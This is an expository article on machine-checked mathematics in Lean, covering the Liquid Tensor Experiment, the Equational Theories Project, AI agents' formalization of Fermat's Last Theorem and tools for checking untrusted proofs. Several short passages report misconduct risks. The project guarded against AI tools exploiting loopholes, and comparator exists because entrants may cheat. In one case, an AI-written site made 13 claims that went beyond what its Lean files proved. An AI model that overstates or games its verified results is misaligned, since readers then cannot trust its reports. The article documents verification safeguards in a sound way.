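The team also found a simpler route through part of the argument. To compute Ext, the lecture notes replace each group with a chain of simpler groups, its Breen–Deligne resolution. The proof that such resolutions exist relies on homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. Commelin began by listing the properties that the argument needed from them, and then discovered an easier object that behaved similarly. A progress report, Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, identifies the replacement used in the second half as MacLane's Q′ construction and gives the two properties that matter:

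- It turns every abelian group A into a chain of groups C(A) in a uniform way.
- Applied to two copies of A side by side, it gives the same result as two copies of C(A), up to a standard notion of equivalence.

Q′ lacks some of the good features of a Breen–Deligne resolution, so the team had to prove an extra lemma that if all the Ext groups computed from Q′(A) are zero, then so are those computed from A. They knew of no earlier appearance of it in the literature. As with the Kepler conjecture, the formal proof confirms the theorem by a slightly different argument from the original.

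Scholze also learned why his own proof worked. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The spaces of measures in the theorem involve shapes that aren't convex. For p′ = ½, a simple example is the set of points (x, y) with

$$\sqrt{|x|} + \sqrt{|y|} \le 1.$$

The set of points (x, y) where √|x| + √|y| is at most 1 is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, where the sum is about 1.41. The proof avoids the real numbers by working with series that have whole-number coefficients, much as 3.14 stands for 3 + T + 4T² with T = 1/10. Scholze hadn't understood why this detour was necessary. The team had to formalize Gordan's lemma, a result from convex geometry, and this made him realize that the detour turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers.

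### Checking the definitions

The final theorem in Lean looks very much like the one on paper. It takes a profinite set S and a p-Banach space V, and its conclusion is `Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0` for every i above 0.

After finishing, the team joked that they might have accidentally defined Ext to be always zero, which would make the theorem trivially true. Nobody could rule this out by reading all the definitions, because the statement depends on several thousand of them, mostly from mathlib.

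Commelin and Topaz instead looked for evidence that the definitions behave as they should. Four days after the project's completion, as Commelin (2022), in *examples*, records, they settled on a folder of short files about the objects in the theorem. Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* goes through the files for readers with little experience of Lean. Among other things, Lean checked that:

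- The real numbers are an ordered field with no gaps, and any other such field is an exact copy of them.
- The condensed group built from V has the expected content: over a profinite set S, it consists of the continuous functions from S to V.
- The space of measures matches a second, more familiar description of the same space.
- Ext¹ of the group of remainders modulo n with itself has n elements and is again that group. For n = 2 this is the example of the two groups with four elements. It would fail if Ext were always zero.
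- Ext has a "universal" property that singles it out from other constructions of its kind.

The calculation with remainders tests only one case, so a faulty definition could pass it by luck. The facts about the real numbers and the universal property of Ext are much stronger checks, because each determines the object completely, and a definition that satisfies them can't be wrong in any way that matters. A skeptic still has to read the examples and trust the definitions they use, but that is far less work than reading thousands of definitions.

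Scholze was less interested in this kind of evidence. He thought checking the definitions was infeasible, and said it is easier for a person to judge whether a proof contains enough ideas than to be certain that every definition is right. His confidence "radically changed" when he watched the team translate his manuscript line by line and catch small slips.

### What the eighteen months paid for

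Scholze says the first six months removed all his doubt. The remaining year went to the step from Theorem 9.4 to the main theorem, which had never worried him. That year's work was more useful to other mathematicians than to him. Without it, anyone who wanted to use the main theorem would have had to check that step or trust Scholze, and the project began because he was unsure of his own proof.

Checking the proof took specialists a year and a half, with the proof's author on hand to explain it. That much work is reasonable for a theorem that is meant to support a new foundation for part of mathematics and that no referee seemed likely to check thoroughly, but it would be hard to justify for an ordinary paper. Much of the effort went into general algebra that Lean lacked at the time. The team set aside a directory of this material to move into mathlib, so a similar project could start with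 more of the groundwork done.

Mathematicians can now cite the theorem on paper without rereading its proof, but citing it in Lean is harder. The team wrote the project in Lean 3 because Lean 4 didn't yet have the necessary library. Mathlib has since moved to Lean 4, and a new Lean 4 project can't import the 2022 code until someone translates it.

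## The Equational Theories Project: 22 million results from many hands

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began with a written proof that needed checking, but the mathematician Terence Tao wanted to know whether similar tools could help a large group find new results. Petracci explains in *Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project* that one person's mistake can ruin everyone's work, so mathematicians usually work in small groups who trust each other. If Lean checked every contribution, strangers could join. Tao launched the project on September 25, 2024, with a problem in algebra that splits into 22,028,942 separate questions. By April 14, 2025, the volunteers had settled all of them, with the underlying proofs in Lean.

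### Magmas and laws

A magma is a set with an operation, written ⋄, that takes any two elements and gives an element of the same set. The integers with addition are a magma, and so are the integers with subtraction. An equational law is an equation that must hold whatever elements replace its letters. Addition obeys the commutative law, x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, but subtraction doesn't.

One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. Two short laws, with the project's numbering, show both possible answers:

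- Law 3: x = x ⋄ x
- Law 4: x = x ⋄ y

Law 4 implies law 3, because law 4 holds for every y, including y = x. Law 3 doesn't imply law 4, and a single magma is enough to show this. Petracci's example has two elements, 0 and 1, with 0 ⋄ 0 = 0 and every other combination equal to 1. Law 3 holds because 0 ⋄ 0 = 0 and 1 ⋄ 1 = 1. Law 4 fails because 0 ⋄ 1 is 1, not 0.

The project covered every law that uses ⋄ at most four times. There are 4,694 of them, counting laws as the same if they differ only in the names of the letters or the order of the two sides. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications. No general procedure can settle every question of this kind, and nobody had studied most of the laws before.

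### How a few theorems answer millions of questions

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that 8,178,279 of the implications are true and 13,855,357 are false. (These totals include the trivial fact that each law implies itself.) The project has direct Lean proofs for only 10,657 of the true ones and 586,925 of the false ones. The other answers follow from a few rules:

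1. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
2. If A implies C but not D, then C doesn't imply D. Otherwise A would imply D by way of C.
3. If B implies C but A doesn't imply C, then A doesn't imply B, for the same reason.
4. If A implies B, then the mirror image of A implies the mirror image of B.

The dual, or mirror image, of a law swaps the two sides of every ⋄, so the dual of x = x ⋄ y is x = y ⋄ x. Swapping the order of the operation turns any magma that obeys a law into one that obeys its dual. A proof of whether one law implies another therefore also settles the question for their duals.

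The biggest saving comes from law 2, x = y. It holds only in magmas with a single element, where every other law holds as well, so law 2 implies every other law. Any law that implies law 2 is therefore equivalent to it. One example is x = y ⋄ z, where the right side stays the same when x changes, so all elements must be equal. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 are equivalent to x = y, counting law 2 itself. To settle every implication from these laws, it is enough to prove that each of the other 1,495 implies x = y, and that x = y implies each of the 4,693 other laws. By the first rule, those 6,188 theorems give about seven million implications, or 86 percent of all the true ones.

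A single magma can refute many implications. One theorem in the project describes a magma with six elements that obeys two of the laws and violates 23 others. Neither of the two laws can imply any of the 23, so 25 checks refute 46 implications. Contributors used theorems like this one to refute most of the 586,925 false implications.

Ordinary programs outside Lean use the four rules to work out the consequences, because stating all 22 million answers as separate theorems would take far too long to compile. The complete table of answers is therefore not a Lean theorem. Vlad Tsyrklevich, one of the contributors, warned in October 2024 that a bug in these programs could make the table less complete than everyone believed. Bolan and colleagues write that a single theorem covering the whole table is possible in principle.

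The gap hardly matters to someone who needs only one implication. The project's website can list the Lean theorems behind any answer, and a reader can chain them together in Lean, as `three_evens` did with two uses of `even_plus_even`. Anyone who relies on the table as a whole, for example to count how many laws have some property, also trusts the programs.

### Finding the proofs

Most of the false implications fell to brute force. A program went through all the magmas with two to four elements, about 4.3 billion of them, in 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these magmas refute 13,632,566 implications, which is 98 percent of the false ones. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ magmas with five elements, too many to search, so contributors looked at promising families instead. One family uses ordinary arithmetic with remainders. Take the numbers from 0 to 10, let x ⋄ y be the remainder of x +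 7y on division by 11, and consider law 1286:

$$x = y \diamond (((x \diamond y) \diamond x) \diamond y)$$

The right side simplifies to 56x + 99y. Since 55 and 99 are multiples of 11, this leaves the same remainder as x, and the law holds. But x ⋄ x is 8x, which is usually different from x, so law 1286 doesn't imply law 3.

For the true implications, contributors relied on automated theorem provers, programs that search for a proof without human guidance. Vampire was the most productive. These provers are complicated and can have bugs, and their users make mistakes too. In Prover9, leaving out "for all" in the wrong place changes the meaning of a formula. Bolan and colleagues admit that they did this more than once and got false proofs. Those proofs were for a follow-up project on which implications hold for finite magmas. Whether law 677 implies law 255 for finite magmas is still open,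 as is the dual question.

The project therefore treated a prover's output as a suggestion. Vampire can print the steps of its proof, so contributors wrote Lean versions of the kinds of step it uses, and a script turned each printout into a Lean proof. One of the results is that law 999 implies law 86:

- Law 999: x = y ⋄ ((z ⋄ w) ⋄ (y ⋄ x))
- Law 86: x = y ⋄ (z ⋄ (y ⋄ x))

The laws differ only in that law 999 has z ⋄ w where law 86 has z. Under law 999, every element x equals y ⋄ (something), so every element is the result of combining two elements. The z in law 86 can therefore always be written in the form z ⋄ w, and law 86 follows. Vampire uses the same idea in a proof by contradiction. It assumes that law 86 fails for some three elements, applies law 999 to itself, and concludes that one of the elements is different from itself. As with a faulty tactic, a bug in Vampire or in the script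 could waste time but couldn't make Lean accept a false theorem.

According to slides from a September talk by Bolan and colleagues (2025), the simple methods left about a thousand questions open. Some of these implications hold in every finite magma and fail only in infinite ones, so no search through finite tables could refute them. For these cases, contributors developed a greedy construction, which starts with a few entries of an infinite table and fills in the rest one at a time, following rules chosen so that no entry ever makes a later one impossible. The method was first developed for one difficult law, and contributors then automated it to settle hundreds of other questions. Perhaps two dozen questions each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest, showing that law 1729 doesn't imply law 817, took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

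Large language models contributed little. They helped write the code for the project's websites and completed lines of Lean as people typed. ChatGPT made one mathematical contribution by guessing a set of simplification rules for law 3523. Once contributors had verified the rules, they could settle every question about what that law implies. On the hard cases, the models suggested nothing that people hadn't already thought of. These were the public models of late 2024, which were far weaker at mathematics than today's.

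Contributors also trained a small neural network to predict the answers. It was right 99.7 percent of the time on questions it hadn't seen, and 98.9 percent of the time when it had trained on only one answer in 200. Its predictions could help people decide where to look first in a larger survey, but they wouldn't replace the proofs, because an error rate of 0.3 percent means about 66,000 wrong answers in the full table, with nothing to show which ones they are.

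### From conjectured to proved

People and programs produced answers much faster than anyone could formalize them, so the Equational Theories Project labeled an answer "proven" if Lean had checked it and "conjectured" if not, whether it came from a professor's written argument or a prover's output. Contributors recorded conjectured answers in the Lean code with a special keyword, `conjecture`, and a public dashboard counted them separately. On October 14, for example, 540 questions had no Lean proof, and 22 of them had a conjectured answer.

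The running log that participants kept, Tao (2024), in *Thoughts and impressions thread*, shows how quickly the numbers changed:

| Date | State of the project |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2024 | about 3 million questions open |
| October 4 | about 87 percent verified |
| October 5 | 99.866 percent complete, after Vampire's proofs went into Lean |
| October 14 | 364 questions open by the end of the day |
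| October 29 | 20 questions open |
| November 23 | every remaining question has a claimed answer |
| April 14, 2025 | everything proved |

The last stage took almost five months, longer than all the earlier stages combined. In November Mario Carneiro worried that people would get bored once they had an informal argument, and that some formal proofs would never appear. Without separate labels for informal and formal proofs, the project could easily have looked finished at that point.

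The dashboard could also be wrong. On the seventh day, contributors seemed to have proved or conjectured 99.958 percent of the answers, but the true figure was about 95 percent. The mistake was in the reporting and didn't affect any proof.

### Working with strangers

More than fifty people took part, many of whom had never met. Some had no graduate training in mathematics, and others had never used Lean. Matthew Bolan, who is listed first on the paper, contributed mathematical constructions and wrote in November 2024 that he didn't know any Lean. Earlier open collaborations in mathematics, known as Polymath projects, had moderators who read and combined everyone's contributions, but nobody could do that for 22 million results.

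Organizers posted tasks on the code-hosting site GitHub. A volunteer claimed a task by leaving a comment, and a script prevented anyone else from claiming it at the same time. Often one person found an argument and another formalized it. When a volunteer submitted a proof, automatic checks compiled the project, then ran the proofs through Lean's kernel again and through lean4lean, a separately written checker. The checks also looked for unexpected axioms, partly to guard against AI tools exploiting loopholes. The project also banned proofs that relied on Lean's compiler.

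Lean checked each theorem, so people could use it without judging whether its contributor was competent or honest, and it didn't matter whether it came from a professor, an amateur or a script. The maintainers still had to judge what Lean couldn't check, including the basic definitions and the scripts that collected the results. There were three maintainers at first and later four, and one remarked that maintenance was a full-time job. Bolan and colleagues think a larger team would have reviewed the early code better. For instance, contributors built their own theory of free magmas, the most general magmas on a given set of letters, before they realized that mathlib already had one. By then they didn't think the code was worth rewriting, so the duplicate stayed as minor technical debt.

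### An error in the argument about laws 1516 and 255

One of the last open questions was whether law 1516 implies law 255:

- Law 1516: x = (y ⋄ y) ⋄ (x ⋄ (x ⋄ y))
- Law 255: x = ((x ⋄ x) ⋄ x) ⋄ x

Tao wrote an argument that it doesn't, using a greedy construction of an infinite magma. Lorenzo Luccioli, Pietro Monticone and Marco Petracci set out to formalize it, and Petracci describes the process in a master's thesis. The construction depends on rules that keep it from getting stuck. The final version has seven of these rules. The first draft lacked three of them and had too weak a version of a fourth, and some of its passages were wrong.

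The finished magma also needs infinitely many solutions to certain equations, although each step of the construction adds only finitely many. The draft didn't clearly explain how this would work. The three formalizers found a way around the difficulty and had almost finished the Lean proof when a more serious problem appeared. Tao then rewrote the argument in smaller, more explicit steps, and the formalizers heavily revised their code to match. The revised proof still showed that law 1516 doesn't imply law 255.

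In January 2025, another contributor, Andrés Goens, asked whether people would have found these errors without Lean. Tao replied that somebody would probably have caught them while writing up the results for a paper. But nobody had read this argument carefully, because everyone knew that Lean would eventually check it, and it was too complicated for the kind of casual discussion that had caught mistakes in simpler arguments. Petracci thinks a few of the subtler problems might have escaped human readers.

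The prospect of a machine check had made people less careful, so the case is weaker evidence for Lean than it first appears. It is good evidence for keeping the two labels apart, because a conjectured answer in this project could have had less scrutiny than an ordinary published proof, even when it came from one of the world's best-known mathematicians.

### Why the statements needed so little checking

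After the Liquid Tensor Experiment, readers faced a theorem that depended on several thousand definitions. Here almost every result had one of two forms:

```lean
theorem Equation4_implies_Equation3 (G : Type*) [Magma G]
    (h : Equation4 G) : Equation3 G

theorem Equation3_not_implies_Equation4 :
    ∃ (G : Type) (_ : Magma G), Equation3 G ∧ ¬ Equation4 G
```

The first theorem is that any magma that obeys law 4 also obeys law 3. The second is that some magma obeys law 3 but not law 4. A reader who understands these two, and has checked the definition of a magma and the list of laws, can understand any other theorem of the same kind by looking up two law numbers. Checking that the formal statements had their intended meaning therefore took almost no work per theorem.

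The list of laws had to be right. Tao noticed in the first days that renumbering just eleven laws produced a lot of typos, and he was glad to have fixed the numbering before the project grew. A script generated all 4,694 equations, so nobody had to type them.

Tao chose the problem partly because it suited this way of working. The questions were easy to understand and mostly independent, and many were easy enough for a beginner. Few research problems are like this. Bolan and colleagues give the example of a project in analysis that combines thousands of simple estimates. It would be much harder to put into Lean, which has limited support for such estimates. Each estimate might also have its own assumptions, in which case someone would have to read thousands of different statements instead of two.

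## Fermat's Last Theorem: AI formalization of known mathematics

Language models contributed little to the Equational Theories Project in late 2024. On September 4, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This was autoformalization, the use of AI to translate informal mathematics into a proof assistant's language. Kevin Buzzard was then almost two years into a five-year project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem.

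### Two projects, one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, after Richard Taylor helped him repair a gap in it. The proof starts from a supposed solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, where p is a prime, and uses it to build the curve

$$y^2 = x\,(x - a^p)(x + b^p).$$

Wiles's argument shows that this curve must be modular, which means a highly symmetric function called a modular form encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has in remainder arithmetic. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that a modular form of a simpler type must also exist. None does, so the supposed solution can't exist either.

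Anthropic's agents followed a 1995 exposition of this argument. Buzzard's project takes a more modern route that avoids Ribet's theorem. The two also differ in almost everything else:

| | Buzzard's project | Anthropic's formalization |
|---|---|---|
| Time | October 2024 to September 2029 (planned) | August 7–17, 2026 |
| Starting point | results known by the late 1980s, assumed for now | Lean's three standard axioms |
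| Review of the code | people review every change | AI agents check one another's statements |
| Main output | general definitions and theorems for mathlib, and a readable guide to the proof | a complete proof of one theorem, 13 million lines long |
| Resources | £1 million | six billion tokens (word fragments) of model output |

In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that Anthropic's proof goes well beyond the reduction to 1980s mathematics that he had promised his funder. He had also promised mathlib contributions and a readable guide, which he doubts Anthropic will produce. He also writes that the formalization taught number theorists essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem, since he was already 99.9 percent sure of the proof.

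The agents relied on earlier human work. They used mathlib throughout and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an older formalization that covers exponents that are regular primes. Buzzard notes that the new argument works only when the exponent p is at least 17. The older formalization covers every odd prime below 37, so the agents used it for the smaller ones.

### How an AI system formalizes a proof

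An autoformalization system typically repeats these steps:

1. The system, or a person, turns the written proof into a blueprint.
2. The system writes each lemma in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
3. It searches existing libraries for useful results and attempts a proof.
4. Lean accepts the attempt or returns error messages.
5. The system uses the messages to revise the proof. If it keeps failing, it splits the lemma into smaller ones or considers whether the statement is wrong.

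Suppose a model's first attempt at the earlier lemma `even_plus_even` leaves out the last rewriting step:

```lean
  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ => ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn]⟩
```

Lean reports an unsolved goal:

```lean
⊢ 2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * (m + n)
```

The message shows what is still missing, so the model can look for a lemma that multiplies out brackets, find `Nat.mul_add`, add it to the list and try again. Other errors are harder to diagnose. On the ninth day of the Fermat run, a file failed with the message "Ambiguous term", and Claude worked out that two different things in mathlib are named Gamma.

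Lean gives no error when a lemma is true but has the wrong meaning. In the chat thread where Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, answered questions about an earlier project, Jason Rute gave the example of a system that needs the fact that ½ is less than 1 and writes:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean takes 1 and 2 to be natural numbers here, and division of natural numbers rounds down, so the theorem means 0 < 1. The mistake is noticed only when a later proof about real numbers can't use the lemma. Poiroux replied that such mistakes had happened a few times. Like the bugs in Vampire, they waste effort but can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

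### How the agents divided the work

The first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, concludes that an agent's working environment matters as much as the model. The group is judging its own product, but the failed attempts are some evidence for its view.

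The platform's unit of work is a card, which holds one theorem statement and, eventually, a proof that Lean has accepted. A proof may use other cards that are still unproved, and *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a proof a proof-sketch. It works like a blueprint entry that still depends on a `sorry`, and the platform marks the theorem proved as soon as the last missing proof arrives. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so no agent can break another's work.

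Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents wrote the statements, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had argued about but not computed.

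The only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem. They occasionally offered encouragement or set priorities, as when Peng asked the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", one of the deep results the proof needs. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of that part, but they finished it that evening.

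Prove2Me normally requires more human review. Whoever starts a project must approve the main theorem, its definitions and the major lemmas one by one. To help people who can't read Lean, an AI given only the code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. The person still has to spot any difference, and the translation itself could be wrong.

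### Checking 13 million lines

Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved at about 10 p.m. on August 17. One agent told the project's readers that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The caution was reasonable because the platform had compiled each card separately, using only the statements of the cards that card relied on. Two cards that relied on each other could therefore both pass without either being proved.

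Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform and then built everything as a single Lean project, where circular arguments are impossible. The build confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a short reference file that imports only mathlib. It also rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the proof. The build also derives mathlib's statement of the theorem, so a reader can check what the agents proved without reading any of their definitions.

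Buzzard's own check was harder to arrange. He writes on Xena that he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because Lean files can run arbitrary programs and AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine, though it took nearly 20 times as long as mathlib, and comparator accepted it.

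Anthropic reports that a full build on a similar machine took 5 hours and 52 minutes. That is at most about 560 core-hours, far less than the 5,000 processor-hours that the hardest calculation in the Kepler proof took. The main obstacle for an outsider is memory, but anyone can rent a machine of this size, so a skeptic doesn't have to use Anthropic's hardware as Buzzard did. Most mathematicians who cite the proof will still rely on the few people who have compiled it. That is better than relying on a referee's opinion, because anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check exactly.

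Proofs of this size may become common. Anthropic called this one the largest Lean proof ever constructed, but according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came with 17 million lines.

### What others can reuse

Other people can safely use the final theorem, but the intermediate theorems need more care because the agents proved only the special cases needed for the final proof. For instance, the code contains a version of Ribet's theorem, but the project's documentation warns against citing it, or any of the other famous results, as a formalization of the general theorem.

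About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with Buzzard's project. Claude reported that its files have no comments, that about two in five of their theorem statements repeat one from another file word for word, and that a single update of Lean and mathlib forced changes to 26 percent of the proof files. Claude suggested that people could use the code as a worked reference when they write general versions for mathlib.

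Buzzard was more positive in a comment to Anthropic, saying that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon" because this proof has so many layers. The agents built reliably on one another's results. It is less clear whether mathematicians outside the project will find those results useful.

### A proof with two assumptions

In 1946 Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs. He conjectured that for some constant C and all large n, the number of pairs is at most

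$$n^{\,1 + C/\log\log n},$$

where the exponent gets closer and closer to 1 as n grows. On May 20, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The formal version, which Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, posted as a challenge for AI systems, is that there is a fixed δ > 0 and there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs. Nine mathematicians checked the argument themselves and published a shorter version, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

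About a week after the announcement, Logical Intelligence had formalized the proof in 33,087 lines of Lean with its system Aleph Prover. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) explains that the formal proof assumes two textbook theorems because mathlib doesn't have them. The project started with about 30 such assumptions.

Both theorems concern groups. Let d be the smallest number of elements that generate a group, and let r be the number of independent relations those elements must satisfy.

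- The Golod–Shafarevich inequality says that d² < 4r for every finite group whose size is a power of a prime (apart from the group with one element).
- Shafarevich's bound says that r is at most d plus a constant, for a certain group attached to a number field (a system of numbers that extends the fractions).

The counterexample needs an endless tower of number fields, which exists if the corresponding group is infinite. If the group were finite, the two theorems together would give

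$$\frac{d^2}{4} < r \le d + c,$$

where c also counts some extra relations that the construction imposes. With d = 20 and c = 10, for example, this would mean 100 < 30. The construction makes d large enough to produce a contradiction of this kind, so the group is infinite.

Logical Intelligence's result is a conditional checkpoint. The machine has checked that the counterexample follows from the two theorems, but not the theorems themselves. In Lean, the idea looks like this, with invented names:

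```lean
theorem counterexample (h₁ : GolodShafarevich) (h₂ : ShafarevichBound) :
    ErdosConjectureFalse := ...

theorem full_counterexample : ErdosConjectureFalse :=
  counterexample golodShafarevich_proof shafarevichBound_proof
```

The first theorem takes the two assumptions as inputs. Once somebody has proved them, the second theorem supplies the proofs, and nobody needs to change the long argument that depends on them. Until then, a reader knows exactly which two claims to look up. Somebody also has to check that the Lean versions match the textbooks, because a misstated assumption might be false, which would make the conditional result worthless. Buzzard found errors in Aleph Prover's first statements of the assumed theorems, and the system corrected them in a second round.

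In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard writes that the number theory behind the assumptions takes more than 100 pages to prove, and that formalizing it had seemed like a fantasy in 2025. But on June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. Alexeev had steered the company's model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. That is about 36 times as long as the conditional version and half the size of mathlib.

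A public repository, plby's *Erdos90*, contains Sol's proof of the whole counterexample, so Alexeev seems to have started from scratch instead of filling in Logical Intelligence's two gaps. To join the two projects, someone would have to extract the missing theorems from Sol's code and show that they, and every definition they use, match the versions Logical Intelligence assumed.

An assumption can also be removed by finding a proof that doesn't need it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used simpler number theory to disprove Erdős's exact conjecture in one page. His proof beats the conjectured bound for every constant C, but not by a fixed power of n. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* records that three AI systems formalized it in one working day, June 11, with no extra assumptions. This full machine-checked proof came two weeks before Alexeev's and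 is enough for anyone who needs to know only that Erdős was wrong.

### The falling cost

In September 2025, the company Math, Inc. announced a formal proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number. Its agent, Gauss, took about three weeks, while an earlier human-led project on the theorem had taken about 18 months. The comparison is skewed in Gauss's favor because many people in the earlier project were still learning Lean and Gauss adapted some of their files. Gauss also relied heavily on people, who wrote the blueprint, broke up steps when the agent got stuck, and checked the most important statements. Rute didn't think the approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem. When Rute wondered how Buzzard would feel if Math, Inc. formalized it first, Buzzard replied, "I would be elated!"

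By May 2026, according to Hales, a group at Meta had autoformalized a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks in a project called ATLAS. Chen and colleagues report that one organization formalized a combinatorics textbook in a week with 30,000 agents, at an estimated cost of $100,000 in metered model use. They also report that contributors to Prove2Me spent 13 days that summer formalizing a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs). The contributors produced slightly more Lean code than the combinatorics project did, using two subscriptions at about $200 a month each.

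Chen and colleagues warn that the two figures behind the apparent 250-fold price drop in a few months aren't comparable, since a flat-rate subscription may cost far less than the computing it pays for. The books were also different, and the later project used stronger models. But for someone with a subscription, the price is now low. In a small experiment at Anthropic, agents on three personal plans took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic's announcement gives no price for the Fermat proof, and Buzzard wonders whether it cost more than his £1 million.

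Mathematicians who want to check their own papers now mainly need to learn enough Lean to read the statements. About ten hours of classes were enough for Taylor, who says he was probably the worst student in the course. In early 2026 he and a collaborator used AI to formalize two of their papers within a month, and more than a dozen others in their field have since done the same. He has published instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model. Taylor also uses Lean while still working on a paper. A paper of more than 100 pages in his field usually has five or six largely separate parts, and an error in any one of them can invalidate the whole paper. He calls the verified parts "checkpoints" and says they let him take bigger risks with the rest.

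## OpenAI's 722 papers: does the formal statement match the claim?

Readers could easily tell what Anthropic's agents had proved, because mathlib already had a trusted statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. New research rarely comes with a ready-made formal statement. When OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-written mathematics on October 6, 2026, many of them with Lean code, readers had to work out for each paper whether the code proved what the paper claimed.

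### What OpenAI released

An internal OpenAI model produced the papers. The company gave it about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company published Lean code for many of the proofs and promised to add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes a warning from OpenAI's notes that some results without Lean code "could have issues".

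In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired within four days, though they consider repairs normal for research at this level. According to Buzzard, none of the three papers with the sign error had Lean code.

Less than half of the release came with a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean proof for 42 percent of the 372 problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that around 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. He also wrote that 290 theorems did, which would be 40 percent of the 722 papers if each theorem belonged to a different paper.

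For around 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, that a number called the multiplicity can't decrease from a ring to a certain kind of larger ring. The theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself, but a reader who saw the paper listed with Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were still incomplete.

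### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before accepting that a theorem "is checked in Lean", especially if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

In mid-November, he wrote that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody had yet answered all four. He had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

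Lean and mathlib change constantly, so a standalone file that compiles on its author's computer may fail on someone else's. The Lean prover community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks for a full project, which records the exact versions it needs. It also warns authors to make sure the build includes the file with the main theorem, because otherwise the project can compile without errors even though Lean never checks the proof.

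As earlier examples showed, code that compiles may still only define the statement, rely on an extra axiom or redefine familiar notation.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by an AI model checked its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled. Eight theorems in other files now depended on the axiom `Classical.choice`, which their pages said they avoided. Nobody had edited the files, but Lean's core library now had a different proof of a general fact that the theorems relied on. After repairs, all 26 files passed six different kernels. The comparison of statements went worst. AI agents read every sentence on the site about what the files prove and found 13 claims that went further than the Lean code, each with a valid proof of something weaker. This is one small site, and the agents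 may have missed some errors.

### How comparator tests a proof

Comparator, one of the tools that checked Anthropic's Fermat proof, automates most of this work. Its developers built it for AI mathematics competitions, where entrants have an incentive to cheat. The Lean manual describes it as the gold standard for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

The user writes a short challenge file with the definitions and the theorem, and `sorry` for the proof:

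```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

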